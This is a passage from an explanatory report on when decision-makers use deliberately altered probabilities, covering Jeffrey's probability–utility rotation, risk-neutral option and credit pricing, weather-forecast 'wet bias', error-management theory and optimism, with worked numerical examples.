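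A traveller who sides with the critics can't safely use the rotated numbers. Suppose there is also a side road, which she thinks she is very unlikely to take. It is worth 0.3 in both worlds, slightly more than the left path's 0.25. After the rotation, the side road's desirability is 1.06 and the left path's is 0.97, so Jeffrey's rule still picks the side road. But if she refuses to treat her choice as evidence and gives each world its overall probability of 50%, the left path seems to be worth (3.73 + 0.06) / 2, or about 1.90, and she takes it by mistake. With the original numbers, both rules pick the side road.

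Another commenter pointed out that one can form the same ratios from the probabilities an act would bring about, rather than the ones it is evidence for. The arithmetic would then work, but the traveller would have to believe that her choice of path influences which world she is in, which is at least as strange.

### The founder's 90%

Jeffrey's theory allows the startup founder a restricted form of her comfortable belief. Suppose again that she gives herself a 50% chance of building. (Demski says that such numbers could be anything without changing the decision.) With c at about 0.86 and d at about 0.097, she believes that the product has a 90% chance of success if she builds. With a = 1 and b = 0, building and succeeding is now worth 1.15 and building and failing is still worth 0, so building is worth 1.03. The cash sale is worth 1.06 in either state, so she correctly sells.

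But if she sells, she still gives the product only a 10% chance of success. "Sell and succeed" and "sell and fail" bring her the same money, so they are equally desirable, and no exchange can change the ratio of their probabilities. If she accepts the second buyer's offer of 5, payable only on success, she needs a third probability of success, about 83%. She wanted one convenient probability but now needs a different one for each option, even though the market is the same in each case and she never thought her decision affected it.

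She also can't decide to be 90% confident of success overall. With an even chance of building, her confidence can rise to just under 49%, because anything higher would give "build and fail" a negative probability. Full compensation had no such limit, but under it a founder who had sold would hope for failure. In Jeffrey's theory, that hope is a change in her preferences even if she never has a chance to act on it.

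### Whether the exchange says anything about probability

Demski thinks the rotation suggests that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that a probability may measure how much an agent cares about a possible world instead of how likely that world is. Nesov describes manipulating probability as manipulating "half of preference".

Several readers of Demski's post were unconvinced. One called the rotation a cool mathematical trick and asked why it should be anything more. Another tentatively suggested that the result was built in from the start. If you write a ranking as a ratio, you should expect other ratios to give the same ranking, and calling the denominator "probability" doesn't make it a belief. A more sympathetic reader thought the post was meant to convey an intuition, and compared the rotation to the risk-neutral probabilities used in finance.

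The second objection is right about the name but makes the ranking sound less constrained than it is. Nesov himself points out that with P fixed, changing utilities can't produce every ranking. If A, B and C are equally probable and ranked in that order, "A or C" must rank above "B or C". The reverse is possible only with unequal probabilities. For example, if A has probability 10% and desirability 3, B has 50% and 2, and C has 40% and 0, then "A or C" is worth 0.6 and "B or C" about 1.1. The denominator therefore constrains the ranking somewhat as a probability would, though the preferences don't fully determine it.

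Savage's framework rules out the exchange. Its acts have no probabilities, and, as with Mr. Smith, it requires preferences even among gambles that nobody could offer. Suppose an experimenter can attach the golden city to heads and the bandit country to tails, with the chance of heads fixed at 50%. Before the turn, the traveller valued both this gamble and a sure result at 0. After the turn, the gamble is worth 1.73 and the sure result 0.58, so she now prefers the gamble. Jeffrey's theory contains no such gamble, because the golden city can't be separated from its own probability.

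Demski considers it cheating to rule out the rotation with axioms like Savage's. Joyce calls the usual proofs of uniqueness "mostly smoke and mirrors" because they need options that match up results across any two events, however different. That is a fair complaint about a general theory of preference, but keeping acts and states apart is accurate for a founder who already knows that her decision doesn't affect the market.

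Joyce's remedy keeps Jeffrey's theory and adds conditions on belief that aren't defined by preference. He asks the agent to compare events by how confident she is in them, and cites a theorem by the mathematician C. Villegas showing that such comparisons fit only one assignment of probabilities if they are rich and consistent enough. He argues that a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some things unlikely, so beliefs can't consist of preferences alone. The founder can make such a comparison without mentioning money. She is more confident that the product will fail than that it will succeed, whether she builds or sells, which fits her original probabilities but not the exchanged ones.

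## Risk-neutral pricing, where wrong probabilities are standard practice

People who price options routinely calculate with probabilities they don't believe, like the professional trader in Kwa's post. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share on a later date at a fixed price, called the strike price. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 in a year. The accurate probability of a rise is 60%, and the interest rate is zero. A call with a strike price of 100 pays 20 if the share rises, because its owner can buy a share worth 120 for 100. If the share falls, she lets the option lapse and gets nothing.

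The call should cost 6.67, even though its expected payoff is 60% of 20, or 12. A trader can get the same payoff as the call by borrowing 60, adding 6.67 of her own money and buying two thirds of a share. If the share rises, her holding is worth 80, and she has 20 left after repaying the loan. If it falls, her holding is worth 60, which is just enough to repay the loan. If somebody paid 12 for the call, the seller could spend 6.67 on the matching portfolio and keep 5.33 whether the share rose or fell. If the call sold for less than 6.67, a trader could make a sure profit by buying it, short-selling two thirds of a share and lending 60.

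The calculation doesn't use the 60%. A trader who thinks the chance of a rise is 80% also gets 6.67, as long as the share costs 100. Her optimism affects the call's value only if it moves the share price. If enough buyers like her pushed the share up to 105, the call would be worth 10.

The trader can reach the same answer more quickly by finding the probability of a rise that would make the share worth exactly 100 on average. It is 1/3, because a third of 120 plus two thirds of 90 is 100. She then values the call at a third of 20, or 6.67. This 1/3 is called the risk-neutral probability because an investor who didn't mind risk, and who believed the chance of a rise was 1/3, would find the prices of both the share and the call fair.

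A second contract makes the gain in simplicity clearer. A put option with a strike price of 100 gives its owner the right to sell the share for 100, so it pays 10 after a fall. Its expected payoff is 4, but it costs 6.67, two thirds of 10. On average, buyers of the share earn 8%, buyers of the call earn 80% and buyers of the put lose 40%. A trader who used the accurate 60% probability of a rise would need a different rate of return for each contract, and she couldn't know the rate without already knowing the price. If she uses 1/3 instead, she can price all three with a return of zero. *Financial Stochastic Models Diffusion* (Ben Alaya, Kebaier and Sarr, 2024) lists this as a practical advantage of risk-neutral models, along with the exact formulas that many of them allow.

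### Probability times the value of money

The call costs less than its expected payoff because it pays out when an extra dollar is worth less to investors. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, state the general relation. As before, p(s) is the accurate probability of a state. Write m(s) for the value of one more dollar in that state (its marginal utility). The risk-neutral probability is then

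q(s) = p(s) × m(s) / (sum of p × m over all states)

In the example, a dollar must be worth three times as much after a fall as after a rise. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of a dollar gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for the rise and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the fall. The total is 1.8, and the rise accounts for a third of it.

Investors' own trading can produce this ratio. Suppose an investor has 100, believes the 60% chance of a rise, and has utility that grows with the logarithm of her wealth, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she is twice as rich. Her best plan is to borrow 300 and buy four shares. She will then have 180 after a rise and 60 after a fall, so an extra dollar is worth three times as much to her after a fall.

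Another investor has the same wealth and the same kind of utility but thinks the chance of a rise is only 50%. He buys two and a half shares and ends up with 150 or 75, so a dollar is worth twice as much to him after a fall. Multiplying each probability by the relative value of a dollar gives 0.5 and 1, and 0.5 is again a third of the total. The two investors disagree about the chance of a rise but have the same risk-neutral probability. Nau and McCardle explain that this holds for everyone in a market where people can trade claims on every state, because two people whose risk-neutral probabilities differed could still make a trade that benefits both. An observer who knows only the prices can't tell what probability either investor believes.

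Risk-neutral pricing is a form of full compensation that simplifies the utilities, unlike the startup founder's 90%, which complicated hers. The first investor already values dollars differently in the two states. Changing the probability from 60% to 1/3 cancels that difference, so she can count every dollar equally.

### Why traders can rely on it

Without further trading, the investor can count dollars equally only when the amounts are too small to noticeably change her wealth. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays 130 if the share rises and costs her 60 if it falls. At the risk-neutral probabilities, the bet is worth 3.33. If she simply added it to her four shares, a fall would leave her with nothing, the worst result for someone with her utility. But she can also sell 6.33 shares, borrowing those she doesn't own. The sale loses her 126.67 after a rise and gains her 63.33 after a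 fall, so with the bet she makes a sure profit of 3.33. The risk-neutral value is right for a large bet because she can trade the risk away at market prices.

This requires enough traded prices. If the share could also stay at 100, the trader could no longer copy the call exactly with shares and a loan. Any risk-neutral probability of a rise between zero and 1/3 would then fit the share price, so the call's price could be anywhere between 0 and 6.67. Nau and McCardle trace the general result to de Finetti: prices rule out a sure profit exactly when at least one set of probabilities makes them all fair. Prices single out one set only when there are enough different assets. Nobody trades claims on whether the founder's product will succeed, so if she uses 90%, she has to work out the compensation herself.

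Risk-neutral probabilities provide only a price. Someone who owns the share has a 40% chance of losing money, but the risk-neutral figure is 67%. Someone who has sold the call has a 60% chance of having to pay out, but the risk-neutral figure is 33%. Using risk-neutral probabilities to forecast losses can therefore make a position look either more or less dangerous than it is.

Financial firms therefore keep a second set of probabilities, called real-world probabilities, which estimate what will actually happen. These correspond to what this report calls accurate probabilities. Ben Alaya and colleagues describe them as crucial for capital requirements, long-term planning, risk management and economic forecasting. The textbook chapter *Risk-Neutral or Real-World?* assigns risk-neutral parameters to pricing and real-world ones to managing risk, and warns that market-implied parameters need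 not match real distributions "or even comply with common sense". Some calculations need both sets. To estimate how much a portfolio might lose by next year, a bank simulates next year's markets with real-world probabilities, then prices the portfolio in each simulated market with risk-neutral ones. In *Short-rate joint-measure models*, Hull, Sokol and White build a single interest-rate model that includes both sets of probabilities.

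Keeping risk-neutral and real-world probabilities apart takes computing time, and banks don't always do it. Stein warns in *Two measures for the price of one* that practitioners often take "dangerous shortcuts". One is to use risk-neutral probabilities to calculate exposure, the amount that a trading partner could owe a bank when the partner defaults. According to Ben Alaya and colleagues, the regulators behind the Basel II banking rules recognized that real-world probabilities were the right ones for this, but tolerated risk-neutral models because the alternative was so complex. Regulators use exposures to decide how much capital a bank must hold, but Stein reports in *Model Molding for Exposure Computations* that exposures calculated with risk-neutral probabilities "can be gamed" and set to any desired level.

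Risk-neutral probabilities can be manipulated partly because they depend on the unit of account, as the probabilities in the dollar and yen example did. If the trader measures everything in shares instead of dollars, the call pays a sixth of a share after a rise, and its price today, 6.67 dollars, is a fifteenth of a share. That price is fair if the probability of a rise is 40%, rather than the 33% used with dollars. Both probabilities give correct prices, although neither is a forecast of how likely the share is to rise.

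### How far apart the two probabilities can be

The gap is large for company debt, and Ong poses it as a puzzle in *Problems & Solutions* (*Journal of Credit Risk*). The rating agency Moody's estimated from historical data that about 0.9% of companies initially rated A, meaning low risk, default within seven years. Bond prices implied about 8.6%. *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, by Hull, Predescu and White, also puts the implied probability for a seven-year A-rated bond at almost ten times the historical one.

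A bank that forecast its losses from the default rate implied by bond prices would greatly overestimate them. Suppose it lends $10 million to each of a thousand A-rated companies and recovers 40% of the money when one defaults. At the historical rate, it should expect nine defaults over seven years and losses of $54 million. At the rate implied by bond prices, it would expect 86 defaults and losses of $516 million. An insurer who made the opposite mistake and priced default protection based on the historical rate of 0.9% would sell it for about a tenth of the market price.

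To get a default probability from a bond price, an analyst starts with the credit spread, the extra yearly return that a bond offers over safe government debt. The 2026 teaching text *Credit Spreads and CDS Valuation* approximates the spread as the yearly default rate times the share of the loan lost on default. If investors lose 60%, a seven-year default probability of 8.6% corresponds to a default rate of about 1.28% a year and a spread of 0.77%. The historical probability of 0.9% would justify a spread of only 0.08%. The difference, about 0.7 percentage points a year, is a modest reward for taking the risk, but it produces a tenfold gap between the two probabilities because the historical rate is so close to zero. Added to the spread of a company with a 5% yearly chance of default, the same reward would raise the implied rate only to about 6.2%.

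Other studies find smaller gaps. *Measuring default risk premia from default swap rates and EDFs* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2005) used more than 49,000 price quotes for credit default swaps, contracts that work much like insurance against a company's default. The quotes covered 69 American firms in broadcasting and entertainment, healthcare, and oil and gas. For the accurate probabilities, the study used Moody's estimates for each firm. It found that risk-neutral default intensities, the rates at which firms default given that they have survived so far, were roughly double the actual ones on average.

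The choice of firms explains part of the difference from the tenfold figure, since the 2005 study also found a much higher ratio for financially strong firms. The study also assumed that lenders lose 75% when a firm defaults. If they lose only 60%, the same swap price implies a default rate a quarter higher. Using bond prices adds further disagreement, because a bond's yield also depends on taxes and on how hard the bond is to resell. An analyst who attributes the whole spread to default will overstate both the risk-neutral probability and the accurate one.

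*Corporate Credit Risk Premia* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2018) revised and extended the same researchers' earlier work, covering 505 American firms from 2002 to 2015. The median ratio of the price of protection to the expected loss was 3.9. It fell to 3.2 when the researchers replaced the firm-by-firm default estimates with averages for each credit rating, and to 2.2 when they also divided average prices by average losses instead of taking the median of the individual ratios. So two reasonable changes in how they summarized the data cut the ratio by nearly half.

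The date matters even more. The median reward for bearing default risk, beyond expected losses, was 0.75 times those losses in March 2005 and 9.7 times in January 2009, during the financial crisis. Credit ratings matter too, but not in the way the tenfold figure suggests. The reward was 1.4 times expected losses for the safest firms, 4.0 times for firms just below investment grade, and 2.1 times for the riskiest. Rare defaults therefore can't be the only reason for large ratios. The reward also compensates investors for holding contracts that are hard to trade, so it doesn't measure only how much more money is worth in bad times.

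The gap persists in recent figures. *Credit Spreads and CDS Valuation* compares a Ford Motor Credit bond due in 2029, which yielded 5.279% in June 2026, with a three-year US government bond, which yielded 4.09%. If investors lose 60% on default, the spread of 1.19 percentage points implies a default rate of about 2% a year. In August 2026 the credit-risk firm Kamakura put the average one-year default probability at 0.268% for companies rated BBB− and 0.222% for those rated BB+, the ratings on either side of the investment-grade boundary. If Ford Motor Credit were as safe as the average company in either group, its bond would imply a default rate seven to nine times the accurate one. The comparison is rough because it sets one bond against group averages, and some of the spread may have nothing to do with default.

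The two kinds of probability can also move in opposite directions. Credit Benchmark's *10 years of global default risk trends*, which collects banks' own estimates, reports that the default risk of US companies rose by 55% between 2015 and 2025. Yet the spread on US corporate bonds was near a ten-year low. Dividing market-implied probabilities by a fixed number therefore doesn't turn them into forecasts.

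### Market probabilities in public policy

Central banks face the same problem when they use market prices to learn what investors expect. Bauer and Rudebusch (2015), in *Optimal policy and market-based expectations*, advise policymakers to be cautious, because prices also change when investors demand more or less compensation for risk. Banks often turn interest-rate quotes into probabilities of the central bank's next move. D'Amico, of the Chicago Fed, warns against taking the raw quotes "at face value", MNI reports.

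*The Zero Lower Bound Remains a Medium-Term Risk* (San Francisco Fed, 2025) uses market prices to estimate how likely US short-term interest rates are to fall to zero in the coming years, and notes that the estimates are not adjusted for risk premiums. If rates tend to reach zero in recessions, when an extra dollar is worth more, the estimates will be too high.

Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues (2015), economists at the Minneapolis Fed, argue instead in *Market-Based Probabilities* that policymakers should usually choose policies by their expected net benefit in money, using risk-neutral probabilities. They answer the objection that these aren't the true probabilities and don't forecast well by saying that good forecasts aren't the goal. A household may gladly pay a lot for flood insurance even if it thinks a flood is very unlikely, and a government acting on its behalf should take that willingness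 to pay into account.

In the share example, suppose a fall in the share means a bad year for households, and a small public project gains 6 after a fall but loses 5 after a rise. The project loses 0.6 on average under the accurate probabilities but gains 2.33 under the risk-neutral ones, so the policymaker should go ahead. Calculating expected utility with the accurate probabilities gives the same answer, because a dollar is worth three times as much after a fall, so the gain of 6 counts as 18.

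Feldman and colleagues prove the general case in a model where identical households can trade claims on every state. At the best policy, no small change improves expected utility, and the effect of a change in each state is weighted by p × m. Trading makes market prices proportional to p × m too, so a policymaker who maximizes expected money under risk-neutral probabilities chooses the same policy, provided it is the only one that no small change improves.

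The argument justifies using these probabilities to choose a policy, but not to predict its results. It also works best for small changes. A large project could alter how scarce money is in each state, so today's prices would be a poor guide unless traders had already anticipated the project. Households as a whole also can't trade away a large risk as a single investor can, because someone in the economy has to bear it.

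Feldman and colleagues also acknowledge that few households trade options, so prices may not reflect what money is worth to most people. The Minneapolis Fed publishes the estimates for assets such as shares, currencies and crops in *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities*, but discontinued its inflation series in May 2025. Extreme outcomes usually matter most to policymakers, but there is so little trading on them that the bank has to extrapolate.

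## What a bounded reasoner hopes to gain from a wrong probability

Option traders can work with a wrong probability because market prices provide an adjustment that offsets the error and keep that adjustment up to date. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has to make the adjustment herself. She might still choose a wrong probability because it simplifies the calculation, guards against her worse mistakes, or is more pleasant to believe.

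### Weighting states by what is at stake

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 20%. Taking it would leave her 6 units of utility better off if it rains and 2 worse off if it stays dry, since she has to carry it. With only two options, she can multiply the probability of each state by the difference her choice makes there, then choose the option favored by the larger product. The product is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for rain and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for dry weather, so she leaves the umbrella at home. If she has a baby with her, taking it would leave her 12 units better off in the rain. The product for rain is then 2.4, so she takes it.

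The rule never goes wrong with two options, because the difference between the weights equals the difference between the two expected utilities. It is also a form of full compensation. If she divides each weight by their total, she gets new probabilities, 43% for rain and 57% for dry weather. With these, she can treat her choice as mattering equally in both states and only has to ask which state is more probable.

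This saves some work, because she only has to estimate how much the umbrella would change a wet or a dry afternoon, not how good the afternoon would be overall. She can also ignore any state in which the choice makes no difference, such as the outing being cancelled, without estimating how likely it is. The founder can use the same shortcut to choose between building and selling. The chance of success counts 0.1 × 7.8 = 0.78 in favor of building, and the chance of failure counts 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 in favor of selling. She therefore sells, since building would be worse by 0.3 in expectation.

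However, the "chance of rain" is now 43% for the woman on her own and 60% when she has a baby with her, under the same sky. A neighbour deciding whether to hang out his washing can't use either number unless he knows what went into it. When she is alone, the umbrella's benefit in the rain is three times the inconvenience of carrying it in the dry, and this ratio raises a 20% chance of rain to 43%. Dark clouds with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise it by the same amount, so someone who hears only "43%" can't tell whether the number reflects darker clouds or her dislike of getting wet.

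She can avoid this by keeping the probability fixed and changing the threshold at which she acts. The umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 2/(6 + 2), or 25%. With the baby, the threshold drops to 2/(12 + 2), or about 14%. At a 20% chance of rain, she therefore carries the umbrella only when she has the baby with her. She gets the same answers with about the same amount of arithmetic, and she can still tell the neighbour how likely she thinks rain is.

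A third option makes the weighted probabilities harder to use. Suppose she also owns a raincoat, which gains 4 if it rains and loses 0.5 if it stays dry. Compared with taking nothing, the raincoat has weights of 0.8 and 0.4, so the "chance of rain" is 67% and she should wear it. Compared with the raincoat, the umbrella gains a further 2 if it rains and loses a further 1.5 if it stays dry. The weights are now 0.4 and 1.2, so the "chance of rain" is 25% and she should stick with the raincoat. She reaches the right decision, but she needs a new probability of rain for each comparison. Using 20% throughout, she would have calculated one expected utility for each option and picked the largest.

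The LessWrong reader who compared Demski's rotation to risk-neutral probabilities uses a related weighting in his career decisions. He works on AI alignment, and he considers only the worlds in which his work would make the difference between success and disaster. In those worlds, he writes, the problem has closer to a 50% chance of being solved, and his research directions look more tractable. Ignoring worlds that his choice can't affect is sound, as it was for the cancelled outing. But if he is choosing between two projects, he has to keep every world in which either would matter. The conditional probabilities also don't show how rare these worlds are, since they could be the same whether his work had one chance in a hundred of being decisive or one in ten million. They can therefore help him decide how to work on the problem, but not whether to take a different job.

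*Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook that describes the 50-proposition robot, suggests saving effort by changing the utilities instead of the probabilities. Somebody who values obeying orders, keeping to her plans or following her habits will often find that one option is clearly best, so she doesn't need to calculate. For example, if she has decided to go to the shop and dislikes abandoning a plan, she can keep walking until she learns something surprising.

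The chapter offers a similar explanation for a well-known puzzle. An urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Offered a £1,000 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would also rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that green is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. Perhaps these people value known odds for their own sake. Red has a one-in-three chance and "green or blue" has a two-in-three chance, while the other two bets take some thought to assess. Preferring known odds lets people skip that thought without believing anything false about the urn. It can still cost them money if they have good reason to think that the green balls outnumber the red.

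### Rain forecasts that lean towards rain

A forecaster could spare the public this arithmetic by exaggerating the chance of rain. Suppose everyone takes an umbrella only when told that rain is more likely than not, and carrying one gains them 6 if it rains and loses them 2 if it doesn't. The ideal forecast for a 20% chance of rain would then be 43%. But people with different stakes would need different forecasts, and parents with babies would need to hear 60%.

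Commercial weather forecasters have a reputation for deliberately overstating the chance of rain. According to ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019), Eric Floehr compared forecasts with actual rainfall for a book by the statistician Nate Silver. The Weather Channel and AccuWeather regularly did this, while the US National Weather Service was more accurate. ForecastWatch says this "wet bias" is deliberate and protects forecasters, because unexpected rain annoys viewers more than unexpected sunshine. Silver is slightly more cautious in a passage from the book, *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), that a reader quotes on the economics site Econlib. He calls most commercial forecasts biased, "and probably deliberately so".

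Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 forecasts with the weather at 42 places in the United States between November 2004 and January 2006. When the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which was its most common same-day forecast, it rained only 5.5% of the time. On average, its same-day forecasts were about 5 percentage points too high, and in the warmer half of the year they were nearly 9 points too high. But near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

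Bickel and Kim suggest that the channel's software, rather than caution, inflated the probabilities. Forecasters edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then made the smallest change to the figures that would fit the new description. Since the program counted any chance up to 29% as dry, it seems to have treated all the low probabilities as roughly equivalent. Someone who saw only the inflated 20% could easily have mistaken this side effect of the software for a deliberate policy.

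Floehr later joined Bickel and Kim for a much larger study, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), which used almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were still too high in the cooler months, averaging 24.8% while it rained 21.6% of the time. In the warmer months they were almost right, at 22.5% against 21.8%. Its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were too low in both seasons. The National Weather Service's forecasts were too low at every range studied. Part of this may be because the service's website didn't show a 0% chance of rain and seldom showed 10%, so the researchers had to count a missing figure as zero.

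*What's the chance of rain?*, a conversion table drawn from the same data, lists how often it rained after each Weather Channel forecast in the southeastern United States. These are the figures for next-day forecasts:

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained, April–September | How often it rained, October–March |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 12% | 13% |
| 30% | 26% | 32% |
| 50% | 57% | 63% |
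| 70% | 86% | 87% |
| 90% | 84% | 94% |

The low forecasts were too high, as the reputation suggests, but forecasts of 50% and 70% were too low. A forecaster who weighted rain by its importance would exaggerate all of these probabilities. Multiplying the odds by 3, for instance, would turn a true 50% into 75%. Deliberate caution could therefore explain only the first two rows of the table, and the editing software could also explain those.

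There is better evidence that another distortion was deliberate. The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because, according to Bickel and colleagues, it believed viewers would think it didn't know whether it would rain. In the 2004–2006 data, only 95 of its 16,815 eight-day forecasts gave 50%, while 4,082 gave 60%. But a 50% forecast would have been informative, since it rained on only about one day in five.

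Which?'s *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* reports that meteorologists at the University of Reading compared the BBC and Met Office apps with the weather at the university's observatory. On average, the apps gave rain a more than 50% chance 17% of the time, but it rained only 12% of the time. This doesn't prove that the apps overstated the chance of rain, because a perfectly calibrated app could produce the same figures. If such an app gave a 60% chance on 17 days out of 100 and a 2% chance on the rest, rain would be expected on about 12 of the 100 days.

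Whatever its cause, an inflated forecast harms people who already account for their own stakes when they decide. The woman with the baby carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 14%. If she hears 20% when the accurate figure is 5.5%, she takes it, and loses 1.23 units of utility on average compared with leaving it at home. She and the forecaster have each added a safety margin without knowing about the other's. If the forecaster inflated the figure because viewers complained, his margin reflects how much he dislikes being blamed for rain he didn't forecast, rather than her interests.

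### When one mistake costs more than the other

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) makes an evolutionary case for biased beliefs. Natural selection favours avoiding the mistakes that most damage survival and reproduction over being right as often as possible. If missing a danger does far more harm than a false alarm, people who overestimate danger may do better than people who judge it accurately. Where missing an opportunity is the more harmful mistake, the same reasoning favours too much optimism, so one person can be paranoid about some things and overconfident about others.

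Suppose a snake causes one in twenty rustles in the long grass. Jumping back does 1 unit of harm and always prevents a bite, which would do 100. Over a hundred rustles, always jumping does 100 units of harm, while never jumping does an expected 500. Someone who jumps only when she thinks a snake is more likely than not therefore does better if she believes the probability is above 50% than if she correctly believes it is 5%.

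McKay and Efferson (2010) reply in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that when one error is worse than the other, biased behaviour is justified, but it need not come from biased beliefs. A person who correctly puts the chance of a snake at 5% and compares how bad each error would be will jump every time, because jumping is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1%. On average, 95 of every 100 jumps will be false alarms, though she never believed that a snake was probably there. She behaves the same way as someone who weights the chance by the stakes, gets 84%, and jumps whenever a snake seems more likely than not.

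A reasoner with unlimited computing power could weigh accurate probabilities by how bad each outcome would be, so it wouldn't need a biased belief. Such a belief might help a reasoner with limited computing power. A frightened person has no time to do this weighing, and a creature that always reacts at the same level of alarm can become more cautious only by becoming alarmed more easily. An inflated sense of danger would then store the result of a calculation that the creature can't do on the spot. This works best when the stakes rarely change.

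But limited computing power doesn't require the stored result to be a belief. *Bounded Rationality* gives the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's example of a person who catches a ball by moving so that her angle to it stays within a certain range. She ends up where the ball lands without having any belief about its path. A habit of jumping at rustles could work the same way. The same chapter describes computer systems that use more computation when more depends on the result. A person can likewise jump by reflex and then think carefully about where to camp.

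An exaggerated belief also causes trouble when a second decision depends on it. The person in the grass might be hungry, for example, and hunting the snake for an hour might be worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that it exists. If she believes the chance is 84%, she spends the hour hunting, and nineteen times out of twenty there is no snake. With only a habit of jumping, she would still know that the chance is 5% and would look for food elsewhere.

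### Comfort

The startup founder wanted a wrong probability because it felt better. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) treats this as a legitimate benefit, because people who care about their future are happier now if they expect it to go well. Its model gives people the beliefs that make their average wellbeing highest over time, counting both the pleasure of looking forward and what happens in the end. But people also act on their beliefs, and Brunnermeier and Parker wrote in an earlier abstract that biased expectations lead to poorer decisions and worse outcomes on average.

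Their main finding is that a little optimism usually does more good than harm. To see why, suppose the founder has decided to build and must choose how large a company to start. She earns 20 for each unit of size if the product succeeds, and a company of size x costs x² whether or not it does. If she thinks the probability of success is q, she expects a profit of 20qx − x², which is largest when x = 10q. The last column of the table uses the accurate probability of 10%.

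| Probability she believes | Size she chooses | Profit she looks forward to | Profit she will make on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11% | 1.1 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 12% | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | −63 |

One percentage point of optimism adds 0.21 to the profit she looks forward to and takes only 0.01 from the profit she makes. The loss is tiny because she starts from the best possible size, where a small change in either direction makes almost no difference to profit. A second point roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the loss, which is why economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order.

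How far she should distort her belief depends on how much the pleasure counts. If looking forward to a profit is worth half as much to her as making it, the best belief is 20%, and she gives up her entire average profit to hold it. A belief of 90% would be best only if looking forward to a profit were worth almost nine tenths as much as making it. Brunnermeier and Parker find similar distortions in other settings. Their investors overestimate their returns and are drawn to assets with a small chance of a very large gain, and people deciding how much to save are overconfident and overoptimistic.

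The model doesn't support the swap the founder originally had in mind. In the model, pleasure comes from expected utility. Compensating correctly for the wrong probability avoids a mistake but leaves expected utility at 0.9, so she has no more to look forward to than before. *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?* must therefore be about a different kind of comfort that depends on the probability alone. Perhaps the founder dreads being someone who will probably fail, however large the prize is. That is reasonable, but then failure harms her beyond the lost money, and her utilities should include that harm, which makes selling look even better.

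Her choice also switches abruptly from selling to building, rather than changing gradually in a way that would keep the loss from a little optimism small. If she raises her probability of success but keeps it below 13.3%, she still sells, and the optimism brings her no pleasure because she gets 1.2 regardless of market demand. Just above 13.3%, she builds and loses 0.3 on average. Raising the probability further doesn't increase that loss, so for this choice alone she might as well believe that success is certain. She holds back because other decisions depend on the same belief.

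A bounded reasoner would also struggle to find the right amount of optimism. To calculate that she should believe 20%, she has to know that the accurate figure is 10% and work out how each possible belief would change her behaviour. This is harder than choosing the best size at 10%. If she could do it, she would also know that the 20% was false, which might spoil the pleasure. The model is more convincing as an account of why optimism is common than as advice on how to acquire it.

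### Motivation

Optimism might be worth the inaccuracy if it helped people succeed. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) tested this in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*. Participants recommended more optimism to people carrying out a decision than to people still making one, which is sensible if confidence improves performance. In the experiments that measured performance, optimism made people persist longer but improved their results less than others had predicted. Persistence also has a drawback when a project has a 90% chance of failing, because the person will probably spend more time on it and still fail.

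Suppose instead that the startup's success depends partly on how hard the founder works, and that believing in a 90% chance would raise the real one from 10% to 12%. Building would then be worth 1.08, and she should still sell for 1.2. If her confidence raised the real chance to 14%, building would be worth 1.26, and she would be right to turn the buyer down. But the accurate probability would then be 14%, and she should use that figure when she borrows money. She needs the false belief only if she couldn't bring herself to work as hard for a 14% chance.

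*On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on accepting long odds, looks for motivation that doesn't require a false belief. Its main answer is that the prize can be worth it. A career spent on preventing a 1% risk of human extinction may be a good one, even though it will probably turn out to have made no difference. The essay also suggests seeing a small probability as a larger conditional one. If the founder's product needs a licence, for example, its 10% chance of success might consist of a 40% chance of getting the licence and then a 25% chance of finding a market. For any decision that matters only if she gets the licence, such as how to design the packaging, 25% is the accurate probability to use.

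## How one changed probability affects other beliefs

The founder can derive her 10% chance of success from her beliefs about the market. Suppose her product is a folding electric bicycle, and its success depends on whether demand for electric bicycles in general will be high. She gives high demand a 20% chance. She thinks her bicycle has a 40% chance of success if demand is high, but only a 2.5% chance if demand is low. Her overall chance of success is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1, or 10%.

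She must also decide whether to lease a warehouse, which she would sublet to other bicycle makers. She would gain $1 million if demand is high and lose $1 million if it is low, whether or not her own bicycle succeeds. The lease's expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 million dollars, so she should turn it down.

She decides to believe that success has a 90% chance. Some other belief about the market has to change too, and she has to choose which. Raising the chance of high demand is not enough, since success would have only a 40% chance even if high demand were certain. She could shift all her beliefs together, as if she had learned that success was likely. She could replace the 10% with 90% and leave everything else alone. Or she could keep her view of demand and raise the chance of success under both high and low demand.

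### Shifting every belief together

Demand and success combine into four possible worlds. To raise the probability of success to 90%, the founder multiplies by nine the probability of each world in which she succeeds and divides by nine the probability of each world in which she fails.

| World | Accurate probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| High demand, success | 8% | 72% |
| High demand, failure | 12% | 1.3% |
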